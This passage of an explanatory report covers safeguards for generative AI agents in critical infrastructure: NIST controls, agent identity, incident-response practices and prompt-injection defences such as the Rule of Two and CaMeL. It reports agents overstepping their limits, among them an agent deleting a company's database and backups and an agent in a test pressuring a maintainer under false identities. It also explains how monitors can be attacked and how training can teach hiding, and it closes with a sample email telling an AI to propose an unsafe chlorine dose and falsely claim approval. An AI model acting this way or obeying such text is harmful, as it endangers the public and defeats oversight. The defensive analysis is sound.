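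Guarding against an AI agent's errors is easier in a waterworks than on a battlefield. The utility's dosing controller can reject any value outside a fixed range, but no numerical limit distinguishes a weapons plant from a milk factory. The waterworks operator also usually has time to take a second reading, and the plant can return to its ordinary dosing rule. These safeguards don't help where a process is fast or can't be stopped safely, such as flying an aircraft or ventilating a patient. Cummings's argument therefore applies almost fully to direct control of such processes. For advice on slow processes with fixed limits, it supports caution more than a ban.

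### What critical sectors use now

The US nuclear industry has adopted generative AI quickly, though mainly to find information. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum report that nearly all 94 US reactors had been offered AI tools during the year and that most had accepted. One product is NIVA, a virtual assistant that Atomic Canyon developed with three industry bodies and launched in August, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). *What Does Fleetwide AI Actually Mean for the U.S. Nuclear Industry?* (Patel, 2026) describes the decades of operating experience, research and regulatory guidance that create a need for such tools. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has similar plans for its own staff. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*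 reports that its chief AI officer wants inspectors to spend less time on administration and reviewers to find information faster.

Other public bodies use generative AI for office work. New York State extended an assistant based on Google's Gemini from a trial with 1,200 people to its workforce of more than 100,000. Sofi (2026) reports in *State AI Rollouts Are Outrunning Their Own Governance* that trial participants used it to draft memos, summarise documents and process agency work.

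AI is moving into the control rooms of power and water plants as an adviser. In July, Emerson (2026) announced five AI agents for its Ovation control platform. One ranks and summarises alarms when hundreds sound at once, and another explains why a turbine's start-up has stalled and recommends a fix. Emerson says that operators "always retain command". Customers could start deploying the agents in autumn 2026, according to Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents*. The platform's existing adviser answers questions in ordinary language, but Emerson describes the new agents' work as data analysis and pattern recognition, so it is unclear how much of that work is generative.

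Surveys and regulators add little detail about how energy companies use AI. POWER Magazine's *Empowering the Grid* cites an October 2025 survey of more than 160 energy executives, of whom 96% called AI a strategic focus and 42% were still exploring it or in the early stages. In September 2026, New York's utility regulator ordered companies to report on their AI twice a year, including whether it is generative. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) mentions facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service as growing uses. In October, Connecticut's attorney general asked his state's regulator to review utilities' use of AI. He knew that they used it, but the extent was not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

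The civil uses in these reports are office work and advice, as the agencies recommend. But regulators have only begun to ask for inventories of AI use, so a utility could have used generative AI for more than this without the public knowing.

Armed forces have begun using generative AI before Cummings's conditions are met. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cites reporting that the US military used Anthropic's Claude through its Maven Smart System in Operation Absolute Resolve and the Iran war. The Arms Control Center calls for enforceable legal limits on military AI, including a requirement to keep a human in the loop.

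### Objections

#### Models have improved

Much of Cummings's evidence concerns GPT-4, and later models are far more capable. A ban based on those error rates would be out of date. In May 2026 the six agencies still wrote that LLMs "quite often make mistakes", but they gave no figures.

Defenders of the limit can reply that even with a lower error rate, operators cannot predict when the remaining errors will come. Suppose the utility's agent makes 20 proposals a day. If one in 100 is dangerously wrong, the operator receives a bad one about every five days and has reason to stay alert. If one in 10,000 is wrong, a bad one comes about every 500 days, and by then the operator may have stopped checking the proposals carefully.

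The town would still benefit from far fewer bad proposals, and the agent should be compared with the people and alarms it would assist or replace, which also fail. Cummings cites a study in which trainee eye doctors far outperformed GPT-4, but researchers would have to repeat it with a current model to know whether that is still true. Progress has weakened the claim that models perform badly, but it has done less to weaken the demand that an owner know the conditions under which they fail.

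#### Suppliers build AI in anyway

A utility that never chose to use generative AI may get it with the next version of its control platform. CISA and its partners want owners to ask the supplier for a way to turn AI features off, a list of the software components, the location where the model runs, and a warning if the supplier finds signs that the AI can give improper advice.

Suppliers have some reason to agree. Larson (2026) reports in *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation* that Mark Robens of Siemens Energy, which makes power-plant equipment, considers trusted control and cybersecurity necessary for AI in power plants. But a small waterworks has little bargaining power over a multinational supplier, and the guidance binds neither of them. A switch is also of limited use if the supplier has designed the alarm screen around the AI. Individual owners therefore cannot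 easily maintain the limit alone, which is a reason to adopt common purchasing terms or regulation rather than to drop the limit.

#### Advice can settle the matter

During an alarm flood, an agent that ranks the alarms influences which ones the operator looks at first. If it ranks an urgent alarm last, the operator may respond too late, even though the agent has no direct control over the equipment. CISA and its partners acknowledge that operators who depend on AI can miss safety information that the AI missed, yet they allow AI to support operators' decisions. Cummings avoids this inconsistency by ruling out generative AI in weapons, even as an assistive tool.

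This is the most serious difficulty for the agencies' version, because a rule about who formally decides can still let the model's output determine the decision. A better test is whether the operator could reach a safe decision without the AI, using independent instruments in the time available. The utility's operator could do so if the chlorine reading is on the same screen and the dose can wait ten minutes. In an alarm flood, an operator may not be able to, and the AI's ranking of the alarms is then effectively a safety decision. A later section covers how well people check machine advice in practice.

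#### Abstaining has costs

Operators already struggle with alarm floods and slow fault-finding. Emerson claims that the agents it sells cut diagnosis from hours or days to minutes. The US government also expects benefits. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

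Attackers will use generative AI even if operators keep it out of safety decisions. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes a campaign in 2025 and 2026 against Mexican government organisations, including a water utility that serves the Monterrey area. The security company Dragos found that the intruders used commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI to speed up known methods. The intruders failed to break into the utility's operational technology.

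A ban on using generative AI for safety decisions does little to hinder defenders, however. CISA and its partners list threat detection among the uses of AI on business networks, and after the Mexican attack Dragos recommended conventional measures such as separating networks and requiring strong authentication. The "low-risk tasks" rule is more restrictive because it would exclude a defensive agent that can disconnect a machine from a plant's network. Such an agent may stop an intruder within seconds, but it may also stop the plant.

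Cummings also concedes that AI systems cannot mature without exposure to the real world, so a strict ban delays the evidence that could justify lifting it.

### What would relax the limit

Cummings sets two conditions. The first is a method that predicts when a hallucination is likely and how large the error will be, which she wants a national research programme to develop. She does not expect hallucinations to disappear, but she suggests that engineers could mitigate a model's errors once they knew the causes. For example, if a car's vision system were known to fail in the shadows of a tunnel, brighter headlights might prevent the failure. The second condition is a science of testing and certification, with physical sites where systems are exposed to rare situations under controlled conditions. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, Cummings also calls for standard evaluation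 protocols and warns against relying on simulation alone.

The agencies are less specific. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners make their caution depend on the maturity of security practices, evaluation methods and standards, but do not say how to judge that maturity. CISA and its partners tell owners to learn the states in which an AI system fails. They also note that AI may not meet the safety certifications that critical plants require, and that it is unclear whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for operational technology. They would presumably take a certificate for one defined safety function into account, but a high score on a general test of knowledge or reasoning would not address any of these concerns.

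The utility could begin to collect relevant evidence without risk to its customers by having the agent propose doses alongside the existing dosing rule, with no connection to the pump, through floods, sensor faults and changes of staff. If the agent reliably identified when it was about to go wrong and left those cases to the operator, it would come close to meeting Cummings's first condition for that one task. The trial would also have to include hostile emails, which neither of her conditions covers, because a model with predictable hallucinations could still propose a dangerous dose on an attacker's instructions.

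## The case for extending existing cybersecurity standards

Power companies, hospitals and banks already have cybersecurity programmes, with staff who manage access, auditors who check their work, and standards both groups know. Many security specialists would rather adapt these programmes to generative AI than build new ones. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partners state in their May 2026 guidance that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems". AI runs on ordinary hardware and exchanges data over ordinary networks, so it faces many of the same attacks as other IT systems. The agencies therefore want owners to manage AI risks within their existing security frameworks.

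A commentary, FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, applies this idea to the US government. Federal agencies have spent years on zero trust, which means checking every request for access instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. According to the commentary, that work supplies much of the framework agents need. David Soto, head of security at the vendor Trellix, also wants to amend existing policies to cover agents, but he calls the government's efforts so far "barely starting" in IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*

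The incidents of 2026 give this view some support. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, followed failures to manage credentials and network access, which security teams have long had controls for. But some controls work much better than others when applied to an LLM, so the claim has to be checked for each control.

### How an overlay adapts a control

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 catalogues more than a thousand security and privacy controls and enhancements (additions that strengthen a basic control). US federal agencies must select their controls from it. NIST also publishes baselines, or starting sets of controls, for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact.

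An overlay adapts the controls in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue to one kind of technology. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay can select controls, modify them, add guidance and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities. NIST reasons that organisations can manage the risks of AI components with methods similar to those they need for any software, and that many already have staff and procedures for applying SP 800-53.

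In an outline prepared for a January workshop, NIST (2026) matches each known type of attack on AI to the controls that could prevent or limit it. It then notes which of those controls an organisation should already have because they belong to the moderate baseline. Finally, it tailors the controls to the use case.

NIST describes the moderate baseline as an assumption that it intends to revisit after hearing from reviewers. Under the federal criteria, a system belongs in the high category if its failure could kill people or cause life-threatening injuries. A chlorine dosing system would probably meet that test, so the utility would have to add the stricter controls itself.

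#### Least privilege

Control AC-6, on least privilege, requires an organisation to give users, and programs acting for them, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. The requirement already covers programs, so it needs no new wording for AI. In the January outline, NIST changes only the accompanying discussion, to apply least privilege to AI agents and other non-human identities. NIST suggests giving each training process, model service and monitoring agent its own identity, and limiting service accounts to particular datasets, model files and computers.

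The outline is about predictive AI, but the control is easy to apply to the utility's agent. The agent needs to read the maintenance mailbox, receive copies of the sensor readings and place a proposal on the operator's screen. It does not need to send email, delete records or log in to the dosing controller, so its account should have none of those permissions. A malicious email could still distort a proposal, but it could not make the agent delete the sensor logs, because the server that holds them would reject the request even if the email deceived the model. An auditor can check this by listing the account's permissions and attempting a forbidden action.

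In May 2026, an AI agent without such limits deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which provides software to automotive businesses. The agent deleted them in response to mismatched credentials it encountered during a routine task. The company's chief executive told the press that the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone, according to IT Brew.

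Least privilege has two limits. First, someone must know in advance what the task requires, which is difficult when the owner bought the agent for open-ended work. Second, a permission that allows good uses also allows bad ones. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, gives the example of a research agent that may inspect code but should not contact the project's maintainer. The utility's agent must be able to propose doses, so AC-6 cannot stop it from proposing a dangerous one.

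#### Input validation

Control SI-10 requires an organisation to check that information entering a system is valid. In ordinary software, this means checking properties such as characters, length and numerical range. A form field for a chlorine reading might accept only a number from 0 to 10. The program can reject everything else, including commands, because the programmer can define every valid input in advance.

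Nobody can write such a definition for email. The utility could check the sender's address and the size of a message, but the content is ordinary language, which has no grammar that separates instructions from data. The same sentence asking for a higher dose until a technician has cleaned a sensor is useful information from the right contractor and a prompt injection from an attacker. A filter that rejected every request would reject most maintenance emails, and an attacker could get around it by phrasing an instruction as a statement of fact.

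The January outline lists SI-10 as a candidate for the predictive overlay but gives no guidance on how to tailor it. It also lists two of the control's enhancements, one on predictable behaviour when input is invalid and one on accepting only trusted sources and approved formats. It omits a third enhancement in the catalogue, on preventing injection, although NIST notes that the list is incomplete.

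The outline comes closest to an answer in its text on detecting unauthorised commands, where NIST suggests scanning incoming data for system commands, much as security tools look for SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. That is reasonable for a model that reads sensor values. For an LLM, the scanner would have to recognise harmful instructions in ordinary prose, and the usual tool for this is another model, which can also be wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend validating input and filtering out prompt injections, but they say only that strong input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks.

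An owner could meet SI-10 in full by replacing email with a form and passing only the form's fields to the agent. This would work because it removes the free text, but handling free text was the main reason for using an LLM. An owner who keeps the email and installs a filter may still satisfy an auditor, though the audit report would list a control with no stated failure rate.

### Where the overlay project stands

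NIST began the overlay project in 2025 and proposed five use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. It plans to cover them in a series of reports:

| Report | Subject | On the project page in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method | Outline of January 2026 |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Outline of January 2026 |
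| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | No draft listed |
| IR 8605C | Controls for AI developers | No draft listed |
| IR 8605D | Single agents and groups of agents | No draft listed |

NIST had planned to issue the first two as public drafts by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June. The project page, which NIST last updated on 20 October, did not list them either. The agency intended to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

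The outline gives sample entries for 11 controls and enhancements. NIST expanded the discussion for all 11 and filled in one open value, but it did not change any of the requirements. This is good evidence that the existing catalogue suits predictive AI, the kind that plants use closest to their machinery. It is little evidence that the catalogue suits LLMs, for which SI-10 is a harder case than any of the 11. Until NIST publishes the generative and agent volumes, owners have to do the tailoring themselves.

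### Other standards for AI security

Owners can also draw on several documents that take different approaches:

| Document | What it asks for | Of whom | Status | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST IR 8596, the Cyber AI Profile | Priorities for securing AI systems, using AI in defence and resisting attacks that use AI | Any organisation, voluntarily | Preliminary draft in December 2025, workshop in January 2026 | None |
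| UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI | 13 principles, from secure design to the disposal of data and models | Mainly developers, system operators and those who control data | Published in January 2025; voluntary | None from the government |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline requirements developed from the UK code | The same groups | European Standard, published in December 2025 | ETSI does not certify; suppliers can declare conformity, and buyers can ask for an outside check |
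| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management system for AI, with policies, assigned roles, risk assessments and internal audits | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | International standard since December 2023 | Yes, of the organisation |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance on security threats to AI systems | Organisations that develop or use AI | Still a draft in 2025 | No, because it contains guidance and no requirements |

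The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework sorts security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The profile helps an organisation decide what to do first. A utility that already reports to its board under these six headings could add its AI agent to those reports without starting a new programme, but the profile contains no test that the agent could pass or fail.

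EN 304 223 is closer to a conventional technical standard. Its principles include keeping an inventory of AI assets, securing the supply chain, documenting data and prompts, testing before release and monitoring afterwards, and a buyer can write them into a contract. Following a standard gives a product a presumption of compliance with EU law only after the Official Journal has cited that standard, so the letters "EN" alone do not make EN 304 223 a harmonised standard. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list both EN 304 223 and the UK code as further resources.

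ISO/IEC 42001 is the only one of the five with an established market in certificates. Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* (2026) shows how the standard's discipline could apply to agents. The organisation registers each agent when it starts work, reviews it periodically and retires it when nobody needs it. Temporary agents expire automatically, long-lived ones keep their access only if it is still justified, and the logs tie every meaningful action to one identity. Many organisations lack these useful practices. But the certificate covers the organisation's management system, so buyers still need separate evidence about the agent.

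### Identity, access and logging for agents

Identity management determines who is making a request and what that person or program may do. Existing standards carry over best here, because the checks take place outside the model.

In August 2026, NIST's *Back to the Future* described how early users of agents were repeating old mistakes. Employees give an agent their own password, so the log cannot show whether the employee or the agent acted. Developers equip agents with API keys, strings of characters that give anyone who has a copy access to an online service. The keys may stay valid for a long time, and people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

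The remedies also come from existing standards. OAuth 2.0, which is widely used, lets a person give a program limited access without sharing a password. SPIFFE gives each piece of software its own identity. Both can use tokens that expire quickly and work for only one service, and another protocol ties a token to its holder, which makes a stolen copy hard to use. NIST adds that these standards will need further development for agents. It also warns that people who get too many approval requests start to click "allow" without thinking, so human approval is a poor substitute for narrow permissions.

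#### NIST's ten tenets

In October, Booth et al. (2026) set out ten design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The principles grew out of a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), the NCCoE had asked which identity standards exist and how they might need to change for agents. The paper drew more than 600 responses.

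Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises NIST's principles. Under these principles, every agent has an identity separate from the people and systems it works for, and investigators can trace the agent to whoever launched it. Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable, and people become involved in higher-stakes actions. The system keeps an agent's permissions separate from its decisions about what to try, and records its actions in a tamper-evident log that the agent cannot alter.

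The tenets are meant to work together. Suppose a contractor asks the utility's agent for staff records that he has no right to see. Under the tenets, the agent's request to the database would carry the agent's identity and the contractor's. A separate program with fixed rules would check the contractor's rights and deny the request. It would not read his message, so clever wording would not help him. This would prevent a confused deputy attack.

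NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. Its project aims to close the gap through demonstrations with commercial products, followed by a practice guide. For now, owners can use the tenets as a list of questions for suppliers, but suppliers cannot be certified against them.

#### The May 2026 guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give more detailed instructions. On identity, they want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a registry, and they want systems to refuse any agent or key not in the registry. An agent should receive credentials only when it needs them, and these should expire when the job is complete. It should prove its identity again before every privileged action and should never be able to change its own permissions.

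At the utility, the agent might receive a credential for the mailbox when a message arrives, and the credential would expire once the agent had read the message. An intruder who found the credential in a log the next day could not use it.

Logging has to cover more for AI agents than for ordinary software. The agencies want records of prompts, tool calls, decisions, actions and permission changes, stored where the agents cannot write to them. They admit that such logs are very large and often repetitive, which makes it hard for investigators to find the relevant parts.

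The last element is staged deployment, in which an owner starts the agent in an isolated environment or with a few restricted tools, extends its access as the results justify it, and withdraws access after failures. This depends on good evidence at each stage, but the same agencies write that gaps in current evaluation methods can make reliable validation of agents' security "nearly impossible". An owner who follows the stages may therefore be extending access because nothing has gone wrong yet, which is a weaker reason than a successful test.

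Identity controls are also limited in operational technology. Some older industrial protocols, such as the original Modbus, cannot check who sent a command. Even if the utility gives its agent a strong identity on the office network, a controller that uses such a protocol will accept commands from anything that can reach it, so the utility still needs to separate the office and control networks.

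### Incidents without an attacker

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling agents that go beyond their task. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies add that they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

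#### What counts as a control incident

The agencies define a "control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or on human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. "Control" here means the operator's control over the agent, not a security control.

Prompt injection therefore falls outside the definition. If an agent obeys an attacker's planted text, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, because the attacker gave the instruction. They treat the effects of a deliberate backdoor the same way.

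NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish control incidents from cybersecurity incidents as legally defined. A cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, which is a computer system or its information, while a control incident is defined by its source, which is an AI system. One event can be both, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A control incident can also involve no hacking, for instance if an agent moves physical equipment or makes a payment without authority.

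NIST had already divided its work this way. *AI Incident Management*, the slides for its May workshop, shows one workstream for attacks on AI and another for misuse and malfunction. Separating them is practical because responders have to look for different things. After a prompt injection, they look for the planted text and block its source. If nobody told the agent to do what it did, they have to examine its training, its task and the barriers around it.

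The boundary is less helpful in the first hour, when the utility's operator cannot yet tell an attack from a misreading. The utility should suspend the agent in either case and classify the event later. If it used the October practices alone, it would also need a plan for prompt injection, which is the more likely problem for an agent that reads outside mail.

The agencies' definition of a control incident does not require harm. Eurasia Review describes tests in July by the UK AI Security Institute, in which agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused. Investigators found no resulting harm, but the attempt would probably still count as a control incident. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figure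 is not a failure rate for products on sale. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The article calls for organisations and countries to share records of near-misses in a common format.

#### The ten practices

National Law Review summarises the practices, which cover five stages:

| Stage | Practice | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
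| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Least privilege, single-use infrastructure, a list of permitted network destinations |
| Prepare | 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Severity scores, drills, a channel for reports from outsiders, independent auditors |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watching the model, its supporting software, the host computer and the network; decoys that reveal an escape |
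| Detect | 4. Protection of the monitors | Keeping agents away from monitors and logs; trying to defeat the monitors in tests |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Preserving models, logs and rejected actions; having people verify the key facts |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stopping affected runs automatically, pausing similar agents, revoking credentials |
| Recover | 7. Containment before restart | Rebuilding from verified copies; checking that the new controls would have caught the incident |
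| Report | 8. Affected parties | Notifying them and sharing timelines and transcripts |
| Report | 9. Government | Meeting legal duties, then sharing further details voluntarily |
| Report | 10. The public | Publishing information where the law requires it, and on time |

An experienced incident responder would recognise most of these measures, and the agencies cite NIST's Cybersecurity Framework for many of them. For the few that are new, the agencies advise operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, to treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor that reads it, and to use a model from a different family when they use AI to check evidence.

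Recovery also differs if the incident happens during training. A developer who simply restarts may reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident, and penalising only the visible signs of that behaviour could teach the model to hide them. The agencies ask developers to design recovery procedures that avoid both results.

In July, OpenAI staff rebuilt the compromised package store and resumed the tests, and the attack on Hugging Face began days later. If staff had first replayed the agents' earlier actions against the rebuilt system, as recommended in the practice on restarting, they might have found what the rebuild had missed.

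A utility could not carry out all ten practices, because it usually has no copy of a commercial model's weights to preserve and may not be able to see the model's reasoning. It would depend on the supplier for much of the evidence, so the contract should specify what the supplier will provide. A lawyer writing in the National Law Review expects the definitions to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits even though the practices are voluntary.

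### What incident responders still lack

NIST Internal Report 8621, published on 2 November, presents the findings of the May workshop. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere attended, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The report collects their experience and opinions rather than measurements, so it is a guide to what practitioners find difficult.

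According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants thought that conventional monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may miss a prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. They also doubted the usual first response to a break-in, disconnecting the affected computer, because an agent may have access to many services and can keep acting through the others. Participants wanted responders to contain an agent by withdrawing its permissions and credentials, which is possible only if the owner knows what they are. Investigators often cannot reproduce an incident because a model may behave differently the second time.

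These findings qualify the case for extending existing standards. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes the report's conclusion that traditional response cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. NIST still plans to revise its existing general guide to incident response, SP 800-61, with a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI. It may also add a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, which would take the guide beyond cybersecurity, and may revise its guide to managing logs.

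### Are outside victims left out?

On 3 December 2026, Ariel Parnes criticised the October practices for leaving the victims of rogue AI agents exposed, in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026). Parnes is a co-founder and the chief operating officer of Mitiga, which sells security products and could gain if potential victims decided that they needed more protection. No reply from the agencies was known in early December, days after the article appeared.

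NIST, NSA and CISA do consider victims in their practices. They ask developers to set up channels through which affected outsiders can report an incident. In Practice 8, they extend notification to third parties whose systems an agent exploited on the way to its final target, and ask developers to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' own responders.

But these measures all depend on the developer. The ten practices are for organisations that run agents. They do not cover how the owner of a hospital portal or a water utility can recognise another company's agent in its logs, whom to call, or how to get the agent stopped. They are also voluntary. The agencies did seek outside comment on the practices from members of a NIST consortium group that works on agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

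Figures from another vendor suggest that voluntary disclosure has been slow. Manifold Security counted 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports a median of 70 days from an agent's first action to disclosure. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% identified the exact model and version. The count excludes unreported incidents, and almost all of it predates the October practices, so it cannot show whether they have helped.

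The controls that this view recommends for the agent's operator can also make an outside victim less dependent on the developer. If a portal gives each user narrow, short-lived access, an intruding agent can do less with a stolen credential. Good logs give the portal's owner a better chance of noticing the intrusion before the developer sends an email about it.

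## The case for designs that stay safe when the model is deceived

Least privilege cannot keep the water utility's agent from proposing a dangerous dose, because proposing doses is its job. Some security researchers address this gap by assuming that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions and designing the rest of the system so that a deceived model cannot cause serious harm.

The usual alternative is a guardrail, which is a filter or a second model that tries to recognise hostile text. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) observes that suppliers often claim their guardrails catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the guardrail, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64% after 20 attempts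 and 92% after 50. Real attempts are not independent. Repeating the same text may gain nothing, but an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula suggests.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they and their defences depend on current language models. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. Training a model to refuse can only make such an action unlikely, so either ordinary code must block it or the system must lack the connection needed to carry it out.

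### Three properties that should not meet

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a simple test for whether an attacker can steal data through an agent. An agent is vulnerable if it has access to private data, reads text that an attacker could have written, and can send data outside the system. An email assistant does all three, so a stranger can email it and ask it to forward its owner's password-reset messages. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft. The outgoing channel can be hard to spot, because an agent that loads an image from a web address can put stolen data in the address. Willison lists more than a dozen products with this weakness, including ones from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The suppliers mostly fixed them by blocking the outgoing channel, but they cannot do that for customers who combine tools from different companies.

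Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from theft to other harmful actions. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

A person or another reliable check has to supervise an agent that needs all three. Meta gives three ways for an email assistant to comply. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment without real data, or send a message only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. An agent may also change its configuration during a session. For example, it could research a question on the web, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening internal files.

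The water utility's agent reads outside mail and has access to a sensitive process, so it has properties A and B. It stays within the rule only while an operator approves each dose. The trifecta would not reveal this problem because the agent cannot send anything out. Nobody can use it to steal data, but without the operator's approval, an attacker could still use it to cause a wrong dose.

In *New prompt injection papers*, a forum post, Willison (as simonw, 2025) objects that Meta's diagram of the Rule of Two marks the combination of A and C as safe, although an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without seeing any private data. Meta's wording partly addresses this, since property B includes access to sensitive systems and a dosing controller is clearly one. But an owner who takes property B to mean only confidential data could connect a mail-reading agent to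 a pump and count only two properties. For critical systems, a safer version of the rule is that an agent exposed to outside text should never control equipment without an independent check, whatever data it can see.

### Six patterns for limiting an agent

The Rule of Two tells an owner which combinations to avoid. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to arrange the parts of a system so that an agent can still do useful work with untrusted text:

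| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The LLM turns a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Choose a wrong but permitted action, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan-then-execute | The LLM fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted data | Change the content of a planned action, such as the text of an email |
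| Map-reduce | A separate LLM without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One LLM plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads untrusted text and returns answers that the planner handles by name without seeing them | Corrupt an answer, such as an address or a draft |
| Code-then-execute | The LLM writes a program that calls tools and tool-less LLMs, and ordinary software runs it | Corrupt the data inside the program |
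| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request once the LLM has turned it into a query, so the request cannot shape the reply | Influence the query |

The map-reduce pattern would suit a utility that receives a hundred contractor reports a day. A separate LLM instance would read each report and return only "fault" or "no fault", so a hostile report could not affect how the system treats the other 99.

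Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also compare designs for an email and calendar assistant. If the assistant plans its actions before reading messages, a hostile message cannot add a step, but it can still influence who the assistant writes to or what it says. If an LLM without tools drafts the replies, an attacker can corrupt the draft and might hide stolen information in invisible characters, which even a careful user who approves each message could miss. Neither design makes this assistant much less useful, since its choice of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger has written.

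### How CaMeL works

The remaining weakness in these patterns is that a permitted action can still contain corrupted data. In March 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere addressed this in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* with CaMeL, a system that combines the dual-LLM pattern Willison proposed in 2023 with labels that record where each piece of data came from.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who wants to send Bob a reminder about a meeting and says that Bob's address is in the latest email. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

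1. The planner, an LLM that sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the email under a name, and the planner never sees the contents.
3. The reader, an LLM without tools, looks for Bob's address in the email. It has to return an answer in a set format, in this case an email address.
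4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it. The address came from an email, so it counts as untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code examines the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or denies the call. Here it sends the reminder if the address is on a trusted list, and otherwise asks the user.

CaMeL adds the last two steps to Willison's pattern. Without them, a hostile email could get the reader to return the attacker's address, and the planner's program would send the message there even though the program itself was sound.

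Labels have to survive calculations, or an attacker could remove them by having the program combine values. In a later extension of CaMeL, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, rank the sources from most to least trusted: fixed values in the program, the user's request, output from outside tools, and answers from the reader. A new value *y* takes the least trusted label among its inputs:

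*label(y) = max(label(x₁), …, label(xₙ))*

A higher label means less trust. An average of nine plant readings and one number from an email would therefore take the email number's label and count as an answer from the reader. This caution can cause a policy to block a correct value.

### A hostile email at the water utility

Suppose that the utility adds 2.0 milligrams of chlorine per litre and wants 0.8 to remain in the water after treatment. If the remaining level is too high or too low, it changes the dose by the difference:

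*new dose = current dose + (0.8 − measured level)*

The dosing controller accepts any value from 1.0 to 3.0. These figures are invented, and real dosing is much more complex. An email arrives that looks like a contractor's report on a dirty sensor, but it also contains instructions for any AI system reading it to propose the lowest permitted dose and say that the laboratory has approved it.

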